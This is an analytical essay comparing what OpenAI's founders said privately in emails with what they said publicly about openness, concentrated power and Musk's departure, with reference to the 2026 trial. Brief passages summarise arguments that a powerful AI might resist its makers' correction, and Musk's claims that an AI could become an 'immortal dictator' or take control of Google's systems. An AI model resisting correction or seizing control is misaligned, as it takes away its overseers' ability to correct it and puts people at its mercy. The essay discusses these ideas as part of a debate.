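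Musk had threatened to withhold money before. Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of an earlier meeting, saying he would withhold funding until they decided what they were going to do. Musk's quarterly donation had been on hold since August. Brockman also said he never gave the firm commitment Musk wanted and that the quarterly payments never resumed, Lopatto and Field report.

Jurors saw the "fool" message on 29 April 2026, during Musk's testimony that Altman and others had misled him about the nonprofit, according to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026). In context, the message helps Musk less than it seems to, because until the afternoon he sent it, he had been negotiating for most of the shares in a for-profit company. He was objecting that Sutskever and Brockman might use his donations and then start a company without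 him.

Altman replied the next morning with one line: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In the published thread, he did not answer their questions about his motives. After talking to Altman, Zilis wrote to Musk on 22 September that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and had found their messaging inconsistent and at times "childish". She said he had told them he needed ten days away to decide how far he could trust them and how much he wanted to work with them. He was also annoyed that they had kept the whole staff informed about the talks, which he thought was a distraction.

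Sutskever and Brockman had asked for honesty, but within two days they had angered both Musk and Altman, whom they were afraid of losing. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* concludes that neither man seems to have taken the criticism well.

According to Zilis's notes, Brockman and Sutskever thought that going back to the nonprofit would still let them raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations if they made a serious effort. Altman saw a clear path only to tens of millions. He mentioned that "Holden" disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Transformer takes this to be Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, had granted OpenAI $30 million that year. Karnofsky had not made a firm commitment.

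### What they said under oath

In May 2026 Brockman told the jury that "the one thing we could not accept" was handing Musk "unilateral, absolute control, potentially, over the AGI", according to NeuronFeed's *Musk v OpenAI trial enters week two*. His wording nearly matches the 2017 email, so the statement shows that he stood by the warning but adds little independent evidence for it. It also omits how close he and Sutskever had come to accepting such control.

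He said that during the meeting at which Musk walked out, he had thought Musk was going to hit him. Press accounts differ on what the argument was about. TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reports that the others had refused Musk absolute control, while Lopatto and Field write that they had refused him a majority of the shares. NeuronFeed mentions a proposal for equal shares. If the argument was about shares, it is weaker evidence of what Musk wanted to do with AGI.

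Sutskever defended OpenAI when he testified on 11 May, despite his apparent estrangement from the company, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He and Brockman both had a lot of money at stake, since Brockman's share of OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion and WIRED puts Sutskever's at about $7 billion. Sutskever also said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he had tried to get Altman fired, so he was not simply on Altman's side. The 2017 email is better evidence than either man's testimony, because they wrote it before the lawsuit and it makes them look bad.

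OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, told the jury in her closing argument that the other founders had "refused to turn the keys over to any one person, especially Elon Musk" (KTVU's *Live updates*). But by their own account, Sutskever and Brockman had been ready to give Musk control until the day before they wrote to him.

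## Did the founders mean to share their research, as OpenAI said?

In 2015 OpenAI had told the public it would use a different safeguard against one person controlling AGI, which was to give its technology to everyone.

### The promise of December 2015

In its launch post of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The wording was careful, because encouraging researchers to publish still left OpenAI free to withhold some of their work.

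Altman went much further that month, when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him and Musk. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", not only by Google. He added, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." So his promise covered the most powerful system OpenAI might ever build. Fortune (2015) likewise reported that the group would make its findings available to the world.

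Altman had told Musk something different in his June 2015 plan, where he expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Three weeks before the launch, he proposed the bylaw requiring board consent for dangerous releases. He may have been speaking loosely to Levy, or he may have thought that OpenAI would rarely need to withhold anything. But the bylaw was meant for technology that might threaten humanity, and Levy had asked about AI smarter than people.

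The founders also had hiring in mind. On 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft opening for the launch post. The draft described the company's philosophy as spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible". In the same email he wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Brockman had told him in November that the message mostly needed to appeal to researchers, especially the ones they wanted to hire.

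### Scott Alexander's argument against openness

Levy also asked whether OpenAI would empower "Dr. Evil" if he used its work. Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had debated "quite a bit". Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor.

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander responded with a long essay, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong person. A villain who could control a superhuman AI would at least have solved the problem of controlling it. Alexander instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. His argument runs roughly as follows:

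1. A powerful AI may do things its makers never intended, and it may resist their attempts to correct it.
2. Testing for this takes time, so Dr. Amoral will win any race in which the two start level.
3. Dr. Good's best hope is that the smartest researchers join him, which would give him a lead that he can spend on testing.
4. If he publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it, and the lead disappears.
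5. In a hard takeoff, nobody has time to build a rival system or repair a mistake after Dr. Amoral switches his AI on.
6. Publishing therefore lets the most careless builder in the world set the pace.

The conclusion depends on the second and fifth steps. If safe AI is as quick to build as unsafe AI, Dr. Amoral has no advantage. If AI improves slowly, other people have time to respond to his mistakes, and Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense in that case.

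His evidence for a hard takeoff was mostly an analogy with evolution. He wrote that it took about 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons. The analogy is weaker than it looks because human brains changed little during the second period, so most of that progress came from people accumulating knowledge, not from a sudden increase in intelligence.

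Alexander's best point was that a government would normally act before any company became strong enough to threaten it. The exception would be a hard takeoff, in which a company's AI became powerful too quickly for the state to respond, and that is when publishing is most dangerous. If he was right, the founders' remedy of openness would fail in the same situation that made their fear of dictatorship plausible. But he may have trusted governments too much. A company could also gain power slowly if officials came to depend on it or if its owner was their ally, and openness might help then.

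### "Totally OK to not share the science"

Alexander's essay was the blog post in Hassabis's 2 January 2016 email to Musk. Musk forwarded the email to the other founders that morning, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. The whole exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Sutskever accurately summarized the essay, including both of its conditions (a hard takeoff, and safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI), and concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He offered none of the counter-arguments that Hassabis had asked for. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that it was "definitely the right strategy" to share everything at first, and perhaps for some time afterward,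 because this helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever changed one detail by worrying about "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware, whereas Dr. Amoral only has to be careless. A well-meaning laboratory can safely keep the science to itself if the danger is villains, but it also needs somebody to check its work if carelessness is enough to cause harm.

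The comment about recruitment is the most awkward part of the email for OpenAI. Altman had publicly presented sharing as a protection against one overwhelmingly powerful AI, but the only reason Sutskever gave in private for sharing everything was that it helped with hiring. He was writing a quick reply, so he may have had other reasons that he didn't mention. The motive was not unusual. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, pointed out that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so even a laboratory with no altruistic motives has a reason to be open if it wants to hire the best of them.

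Sharing the benefits of AI is also very different from sharing the AI itself. Suppose OpenAI had built AGI, kept the science secret and given everyone free medicine. People would have been much better off, but OpenAI would still have decided who got what, and nobody else would have had an AGI to resist it with. Sutskever's plan reduced the risk that a careless stranger would build a dangerous AI, but it gave up much of the protection against concentrated power that Altman had described to Levy. It also made control of OpenAI more important, and the founders did not seriously argue about that until 2017.

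### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Bostrom's paper is the most careful treatment of this question from the period. Several people at DeepMind, including Hassabis, commented on it. Bostrom separated two problems that the founders often treated as one. The "control problem" is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the "political problem" is how to get the people who have powerful AI to use it for the common good.

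He thought openness would make the control problem harder. If a safety mechanism took six months to build after the rest of the AI worked, a developer with a long lead would have time to stop and build it. But if everyone had the same algorithms, stopping might let somebody less careful take the lead, and with more competitors, it would be more likely that at least one would continue without the mechanism. The same problem would arise if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

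Bostrom agreed with the founders that openness would make it less likely that one developer could monopolize AI. He quoted Musk's view that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". But he doubted that having many AIs would keep people safe from the AIs themselves. If developers all start from the same published code, their systems may share a flaw and fail together. The AIs might also balance one another without protecting humans, just as, Bostrom observed, having many modern humans competing with one another did little for the other hominid species.

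He added that if having several AIs did help, a single developer could do a better job of making them equally strong. This would do little to reassure someone who feared that developer.

Whether openness would have helped OpenAI against Google depends on whether ideas or computers were holding AI back. Bostrom included a simple model of the first case, in which building AI requires *k* separate ideas. If a large group has a probability *q* of finding each idea and a small one has a probability *p*, the large group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all. Suppose AGI needs three ideas and a small laboratory has a 10 percent chance of finding each. A laboratory ten times its size has about a 65 percent chance of finding each. If both work in secret, the small one has a 0.1 percent chance of finding all three, against about 28 percent for the large one. If everyone publishes and only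 the last idea is missing, the small one has a 10 percent chance of finding it, against about 65 percent for the large one.

Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power. He noted elsewhere in the paper that computing power matters more when everyone has the same algorithms. Karpathy's 2018 warning about Google copying OpenAI's work was based on the same point. So the case for openness weakened when Sutskever shifted his emphasis from ideas in 2016 to hardware in 2017. By 2018 the founders had a competitive reason to publish less, as well as the safety reason Musk had agreed to.

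Other writers also disagreed about openness. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander and wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. He also discussed how much computing power the first human-level AI would need. If it needs a huge cluster, most careless people could not run it even with the plans, but neither could most ordinary people, so publishing the plans would do less to spread power.

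On the other side, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* warned that by sharing its results, OpenAI was making it easier for others to compete closely with DeepMind, including some who might care less about safety. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported that even people working on AI safety disagreed about the question. Sutskever's view in January 2016 was therefore respectable, and OpenAI could have defended it in public.

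### Brockman's answers for *Wired*

On 21 March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for *Wired*'s fact-checker, which Musk approved. The fact-checker had asked whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research". Brockman wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term but "might not be the best approach" later on. OpenAI might, for instance, want to hold back a potentially dangerous technology for a while. He added that OpenAI would always give away "all the benefits" of its research.

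Brockman made a milder version of the argument in Sutskever's email. Sutskever wrote that it *will* make sense to be less open, while Brockman wrote only that it *might*. Sutskever thought OpenAI did not need to share the science at all, but Brockman's example suggests sharing it after a delay. Brockman also left out Sutskever's point about recruitment.

Still, Brockman volunteered the most important part. He could have answered the fact-checker's question with a simple yes, which would have fitted what Altman had told Levy, but he chose to qualify his answer. That is good evidence against the idea that the founders had agreed to hide their plans. It doesn't show how many people learned of them, because magazines use fact-checkers' questions to correct articles and need not print the answers. The published emails contain Brockman's draft and Musk's approval, but not the final version Brockman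 sent to *Wired*.

### Was the public misled?

| Date | What the founders told the public | What they told one another |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | | Altman expects to discuss what to open-source and what not to |
| November 2015 | | Altman proposes that the board must approve risky releases |
| December 2015 | OpenAI will "strongly" encourage publishing; Altman promises that everything will be available to everyone | Musk says the point of the launch post is to attract talent |
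| January 2016 | | Sutskever plans to be less open as AI gets closer; Musk agrees |
| March 2016 | Brockman drafts an answer for *Wired* saying that OpenAI might withhold dangerous work | Musk approves the draft |
| April 2018 | The Charter says OpenAI expects to publish less because of safety and security concerns | |

OpenAI treated the public fairly on its ordinary research. The founders said they would publish it, and in private they meant to, at least for the first few years.

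Altman's statements to Levy about AGI were misleading, whether or not he meant them to be. Even Alexander, who followed the subject closely, came away believing that OpenAI planned to give everything away. He ended his essay by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had proposed such a process to Musk four weeks earlier. If he had mentioned it to Levy, he would have answered much of Alexander's criticism.

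Brockman's draft shows that by March 2016 he was ready to correct this impression, and the Charter did so openly two years later. Over the whole period, the founders told the public part of their thinking, but left out how useful openness was for hiring. The researchers they hired had the best reason to mind. Some took large pay cuts to join a laboratory that said it would share its work, and may not have known that its research director expected the sharing to stop.

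### The argument in court

Musk's 2024 complaint accused OpenAI of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). OpenAI replied in a March 2024 post that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", as proof. The post's main text ends the quotation from Sutskever's email just before the clause about recruitment, though a numbered note follows it.

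The email is good evidence that Musk knew OpenAI might stop sharing its science, but weaker evidence that he accepted what OpenAI later did. Sutskever had proposed being less open as AGI approached in order to keep dangerous work away from unscrupulous people. Musk could agree to that and still object if OpenAI kept its work secret to make money or help Microsoft. To justify withholding a particular piece of research, OpenAI would also need to show that the research was dangerous.

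At trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the defendants had failed to open-source their technology as the founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He presumably meant the nonprofit's founding papers, since OpenAI published its Charter only in April 2018, after Musk had left the board. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt had told jurors in his opening statement that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

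Savitt's claim is narrower than it sounds. Altman had made almost that promise to the public, in a joint interview with Musk. But this doesn't help Musk much, because he already knew that Altman planned to have the board approve risky releases. Altman could have misled only people who had not seen the emails.

On 30 April 2026, Savitt also questioned Musk about the "Yup". He asked whether Musk's company xAI had made the advanced versions of its AI model, Grok, open source. "No, but it will," Musk answered, according to AIChief's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*, a copy of a live report by The Verge. xAI's handling of Grok makes it harder to believe that Musk objects to closed AI on principle, though it isn't evidence of what OpenAI promised in 2015.

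## What did OpenAI say in public about rivals and concentrated power?

Altman warned the public about the first superhuman AI in two blog posts in early 2015, before he proposed a laboratory to Musk. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the second post in the first week of March, more than two months before his "Manhattan Project" email.

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He allowed that progress might be so gradual that people would barely notice, but he thought it might also look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". He published this description of a hard takeoff about ten months before Sutskever used the term in private. He also recommended *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom discusses what someone with a decisive lead could do.

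The second post was about what governments should do. Regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", wrote Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, because what happened with the first superhuman AI would be very important. He wanted regulators to watch companies that were working on it and to fund the groups that followed the rules. He also proposed three rules for the first such AI:

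- It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly.
- It should detect other superhuman AIs under development, but do nothing about them.
- Apart from that detection, it should have no effect on the world.

The second rule addresses the problem of a decisive lead. Whoever has the first superhuman AI could use it to find and stop competitors, and Altman wanted to forbid it from stopping them. But his rules would have made the first AI nearly useless to its owner and left everyone unprotected from the second if its builders were careless. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of these rules.

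Altman's blog showed that he worried about who would develop AI first, but it did not say who the bad guys were. In May he named a company privately, telling Musk that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. His private plan was otherwise close to what he had published.

### Drafting the launch post

On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk an early draft of OpenAI's launch announcement. He wrote that he hoped OpenAI would "enter the field as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning instead of any particular company. He added that this was "the best way to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution".

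Brockman therefore had both a principled and a competitive reason for neutrality. OpenAI was fairly open about its ambition, writing in its published post that it hoped to grow into a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

Musk approved of the neutral tone, mostly because he thought the draft was too centered on Y Combinator. But he wanted it to appeal more to the general public, because he saw a lot of value in "having the public root for us to succeed". Recruits could follow a link to a longer, more technical version. People usually root for one side against another, so seeking that kind of support doesn't fit easily with being neutral.

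By 8 December Musk had changed his mind about the audience. He told Altman that the whole point of the post was to attract talent and that he wasn't sure Brockman "totally gets that". This was unfair, because Brockman had made much the same point to Musk in November.

That morning Musk and Altman each drafted an opening, both of which are in *OpenAI Email Archives*. The drafts and the published version differ most in how they describe power:

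- Musk wanted to ensure "that the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated".
- Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".
- OpenAI published a wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

The published sentence has nearly the same meaning, because something that is evenly distributed can't also be in the hands of a few. But it expresses only a hope and leaves out the danger described in both drafts. Readers of the drafts might have asked who the few were. None of the published emails explains the change. Brockman's wish to look neutral is a plausible reason, especially since OpenAI was recruiting from the companies readers would have guessed.

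OpenAI also cut an admission, found in both drafts, that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. The published post says instead that "the work is difficult". It does not mention Google or DeepMind.

### The missing word "safely"

The sentence about distributing AI on OpenAI's website now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without the word "safely", which it included on launch day. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the original sentence for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology. Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* quoted the same wording moments after the post went up, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day.

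OpenAI probably removed the word "safely" within six days of the launch, not years later when it had become more commercial. Slate Star Codex quoted the post without it on 17 December 2015, in words that match the current page. OpenAI may have made the change just because "as is possible safely" is clumsy English, but the edit removed the post's only hint that OpenAI might hold something back for safety. Two weeks later, Sutskever told the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

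### What the founders said about DeepMind

On launch day, the founders said in private that OpenAI was in the right. Altman told Musk that people on the team were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", and that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk wrote to the new staff that OpenAI had "right on our side". People say such things to keep up morale, so the messages are weak evidence of the founders' considered opinions. They do show that the founders saw a contest between a good laboratory and a bad one, which readers couldn't have learned from the post.

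Altman was more direct in the interview that he and Musk gave to Steven Levy. He said he preferred a world with many AIs to one with "a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else". In the passage Slate Star Codex quoted, he said that if that one AI went wrong or a villain got hold of it, nothing could counteract it, and "then we're really in a bad place". Altman clearly described the danger of a decisive lead to a journalist nearly two years before Sutskever and Brockman wrote about an AGI dictatorship.

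Musk repeated the idea in April 2016, in a comment for *The New York Times* about keeping AI's power out of any one company's control. He was replying to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who had called fears about AI "hysterical".

A few weeks later, Musk used Altman's discarded phrase almost word for word at the Code Conference, a technology event. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that AI's power should "not be concentrated in the hands of a few". When an interviewer mentioned Amazon, Google and Facebook and asked whether any company worried him, he answered, "I won't name a name, but there is only one." Entrepreneur's *Musk Expects an Apple Car by 2020, Fears One Company's AI Use* reports that he paused before answering, and that he dismissed Google as a competitor in cars in the same interview. Android Authority reported the remark on 2 June 2016 under the headline *Elon Musk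 says there's only one AI company that has him worried*.

Musk almost certainly meant Google, and specifically DeepMind. He had told Brockman in February that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". His answer on stage was softer. He said what he feared and how much he feared it, but he didn't name the company, though most of the audience could have guessed it.

Brockman seems to have taken neutrality more seriously, at least at first. When Google's policy staff asked to speak to him in May 2016, he told Musk he would reassure them that OpenAI did not object to companies keeping their work proprietary and that "it's fine to make money off this stuff", according to The Verge's account of the exhibit. He had little reason to pretend to Musk, who would have welcomed a harsher message.

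Brockman sounded different by January 2018, when he was suggesting possible board members to Musk. He mentioned the head of the Partnership on AI, an organization that brings AI companies together with outside groups. He claimed that Hassabis had originally created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder", but still thought its head would bring OpenAI outside credibility.

### Altman's elected board

In a 2016 profile in *The New Yorker*, Altman said OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

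The question also applies to his own private plan of June 2015, in which he, Musk and three other rich men would have decided how to use AGI. Nothing in the founders' published emails suggests they worked on an elected board. When they negotiated over directors in September 2017, Musk's terms included seats for founders, investors and independent experts, but none for voters. In February 2018 OpenAI's board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky.

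In *Sam Altman, then and now*, Gary Marcus contrasts the 2016 quotation with the safety committee OpenAI announced in May 2024 and asks what happened to the "wide swaths of the world". Marcus is a persistent critic of OpenAI, but the question is fair. Altman had said only that OpenAI was planning a way to hold such elections, so he didn't break a firm commitment. But the plan he described to the public was much more democratic than anything he had proposed to Musk.

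Altman also said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders, and that it wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". That summer, the founders negotiated over how to divide the shares of a for-profit OpenAI. Altman may have made the statement before the talks began, and the founders went back to the nonprofit when the talks failed. But OpenAI did not tell the public at the time that it had nearly become a for-profit.

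### How OpenAI announced Musk's departure

At first, Musk hesitated to associate himself publicly with OpenAI. In November 2015 he told Altman that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement". On 31 January 2018, in the email where he predicted "certain failure", he threatened to cut his involvement to almost nothing and "publicly reduce my association" unless the others fixed OpenAI's problems. He did not want people to think he had more influence over OpenAI than he did.

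OpenAI (2018) announced Musk's departure from the board three weeks later, on 20 February, in a post titled *OpenAI supporters*. Most of the opening paragraph lists new donors and advisers. OpenAI then said that Musk would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise the organization". The only reason it gave was that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI, so his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict".

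The press repeated this explanation. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, reported that Musk was leaving because of potential conflicts with Tesla. ITPro's *Elon Musk steps down from OpenAI board to dodge "potential future conflict"* quoted OpenAI in its headline and repeated Musk's warnings that AI was more dangerous than North Korea and might start a third world war. Those warnings were about machines and war, so they gave readers no reason to suspect an argument over who would run OpenAI.

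The conflict with Tesla was already happening, so calling it a "potential future" conflict considerably understated it. Musk had hired Karpathy away from OpenAI in June 2017 and wrote at the time, "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me." By the time Musk left OpenAI, he was planning to recruit several more of its staff.

OpenAI did not mention that Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, that he wanted to attach it to Tesla, or that the founders had fallen out the previous September over how much control he would have. Zilis told Musk that Sutskever was "visibly devastated" after he left the video meeting.

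The argument over control may not have been the immediate reason Musk left. He stayed on the board for five months after it ended, and by January he was complaining about money, management and a "very weak" board. But merging OpenAI into Tesla would have put him in charge again, so the two disputes were closely related.

The new donors named in the announcement included Gabe Newell, to whom Musk explained that November why he had lost confidence in OpenAI. OpenAI did not give its own version publicly until March 2024, when it wrote that Musk had left saying that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself. It also said in that post that the founders had opposed giving any individual absolute control.

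Organizations seldom publicize their disputes, and an honest account might have hurt both OpenAI's fundraising and Tesla. The promise about donations was also partly true, because Musk kept paying the rent. But the announcement came before Musk had formally resigned. On 25 March, Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and should send Altman a one-line resignation, effective from 20 February.

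OpenAI also gave the public a partial account of the 2017 talks. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft of the post introducing OpenAI's for-profit arm. The draft says the founders had considered becoming a for-profit but "were afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". That matches part of Sutskever and Brockman's warning to Musk, but the draft leaves out their concern about one man controlling AGI and the fact that they had almost agreed to the deal.

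### Musk's "immortal dictator"

Musk became blunter in public after he left the board. He appeared in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which premiered on 5 April 2018, and promoted it on Twitter the next morning. In the film he says if "one company or small group of people" develops godlike superintelligence, "they could take over the world". According to von Aue's *Elon Musk Warns A.I. Superintelligence Could Become "Immortal Dictators"*, the least scary future Musk can think of is one with "democratized AI".

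In his best-known remark in the film, the dictator is the AI itself. He says that an evil human dictator will die one day but an AI never would, leaving humanity with "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape". Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, joined the two remarks, so that the person who develops the AI becomes the immortal dictator. Musk didn't say that, though it sounds much more like the "AGI dictatorship" of the 2017 email, in which Sutskever and Brockman meant rule by a person.

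The first remark is the closer match. Musk told the public that a small group could use AI to take over the world, less than seven months after two colleagues had told him that he might end up able to do so himself. He may have recorded the interview earlier, but viewers could not have known that his colleagues had raised the same concern about him.

Musk also named DeepMind this time. He said "a little software update" could let its AI take control of Google's whole system, "which means they could do anything", as quoted in GeekWire's *Elon Musk in "Do You Trust This Computer?"*. His emails of 2015 and 2016 had not described a way for DeepMind to gain power over its parent company. He only sketches one here, without explaining why Google would let one laboratory's software run everything, and "they" could mean either the AI or the people who built it.

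### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018, four days after the premiere. Altman had emailed Musk the text a week earlier, and Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. The published version is almost identical to the one he saw. OpenAI added a short introduction, changed "assiduously" to "diligently", and defined AGI by "economically valuable work" instead of "economically-valuable creative work". Musk can't claim the principles surprised him, although a two-word reply is weak evidence that he thought hard about them.

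Several passages in the Charter resemble the "moral high ground" section of Brockman's January email. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety, advise governments, provide "public good to the research community" and refuse to take part in a reckless race. The Charter covers all of these in some form, so in this case the founders' private principles became public within about ten weeks.

OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power". This promise is stronger than the launch post because it states the danger directly. But "unduly" is open to interpretation, since any useful AGI would give some power to whoever ran it.

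A bigger weakness is that the promise covers how people use AGI, while the 2017 dispute was about who would control the company. The Charter has no rule about directors, shares or how long one person may stay in charge. If Musk had won control of OpenAI in 2017, he could still have agreed to all of it. Sutskever and Brockman had not wanted to rely on his good intentions, and their reason applies equally to a statement of principles with no one to enforce it, which is not the "ironclad agreement" they had wanted.

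OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This was an unusual promise for a laboratory, and Brockman's "better red than dead" email suggests that he meant it. But DeepMind was the competitor most likely to build AGI first, and OpenAI had not said who would decide whether a project was value-aligned. Sutskever and Brockman had written seven months earlier that they feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. If they still feared this, they could have judged that DeepMind was not value-aligned and refused to help it without breaking the promise.

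The trigger condition was also far from being met. Even Musk's February 2016 estimate of DeepMind's chances, which may have been deliberately high, probably fell short of it. OpenAI would also have needed to know how close a competitor was to AGI, which the competitor might not want to reveal.

The promise about racing is also in tension with the promise about power, because two leading laboratories that combine their work become the kind of unrivaled project that Musk had wanted OpenAI to prevent. The Charter would still allow OpenAI to refuse a partner who might abuse the result, but it gives no guidance on how to choose between a dangerous race and a dangerous monopoly, which was the hardest question in the founders' emails.

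OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating for good policies would not be enough. Several laboratories can be on the cutting edge at once, so this is much milder than Sutskever's 2017 plan for an "overwhelming hardware advantage". The Charter is open about OpenAI's intention to compete, but it does not mention that OpenAI's research director had hoped to lock competitors out of the best chips.

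The Charter never uses the word "nonprofit", although remaining one was the first item on Brockman's January list. OpenAI wrote instead that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it expected to need substantial resources. The Charter also leaves out an investment plan that was relevant to its promise not to concentrate power. Zilis had told Musk on 25 March that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. She wrote that the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", presumably meaning early access to AGI.

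In June 2015, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI. Brockman has described it more modestly. "Our goal isn't to be the ones to build it," he said, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for holding OpenAI to its founding documents. Both descriptions are consistent with the Charter, in which OpenAI said it would try to build AGI directly but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else do so.

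OpenAI has kept the Charter public. In an October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), it promised that its new for-profit company would publish the document. On 26 April 2026, the day before jury selection in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI issued five new principles and warned that superintelligence could concentrate power in a few companies. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* describes the principles as replacing the Charter, which is hard to reconcile with the California agreement.

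### Private and public wording compared

| Belief | Private wording | Public wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google or DeepMind should not have AGI to itself | "One mind to rule the world" (February 2016) | "There is only one" (June 2016); Musk names DeepMind on film (April 2018) | Musk softened it, then said it openly; OpenAI's launch post and Charter name no rival |
| A few people should not hold AI's power | "Not be concentrated in the hands of the few" (December 2015 draft) | "Broadly and evenly distributed" (December 2015); "unduly concentrate power" (April 2018) | Softened at launch, open by 2018 |
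| No one person should control OpenAI's AGI | "AGI dictatorship" (September 2017) | Musk leaves over a "potential future conflict" (February 2018) | Left out until 2024 |
| OpenAI should be ahead | "Overwhelming hardware advantage" (July 2017) | "On the cutting edge" (April 2018) | Softened |
| A close race would be dangerous | "Better red than dead" (January 2018) | Stop competing and assist (April 2018) | Said openly, with no word on whether DeepMind would qualify |
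| The public should have a say | Board of five (June 2015) | Elected governance board (2016) | The public promise went further than the private plan |

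## How well do the documents show what the founders believed?

The founders wrote their private messages for particular readers, so the messages may be no more candid than their public statements. Musk wrote or received most of the published messages. He was the main funder, and the people writing to him usually wanted money, computers or his agreement.

### What the record leaves out

Musk's lawyers and OpenAI have quoted the same September 2017 phone call for opposite purposes. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In January 2026, OpenAI published Brockman's notes of the call, where the phrase appears in a sentence about forming a company, with Musk asking how to get "from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", organized as a B-corp or an ordinary corporation.

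OpenAI's commentary is also slanted. In it, OpenAI credits Sutskever, not Musk, with suggesting that the for-profit should be connected to the mission. But in OpenAI's own extract, Musk calls the new company "essentially philanthropic" before Sutskever speaks.

Some quotations have also changed in copying. After concluding that he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit, Brockman wrote in his journal that it was "not super clear how we get there". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* (2026) leaves out the word "not", so Brockman sounds as if he had a plan when he was unsure how to do it.

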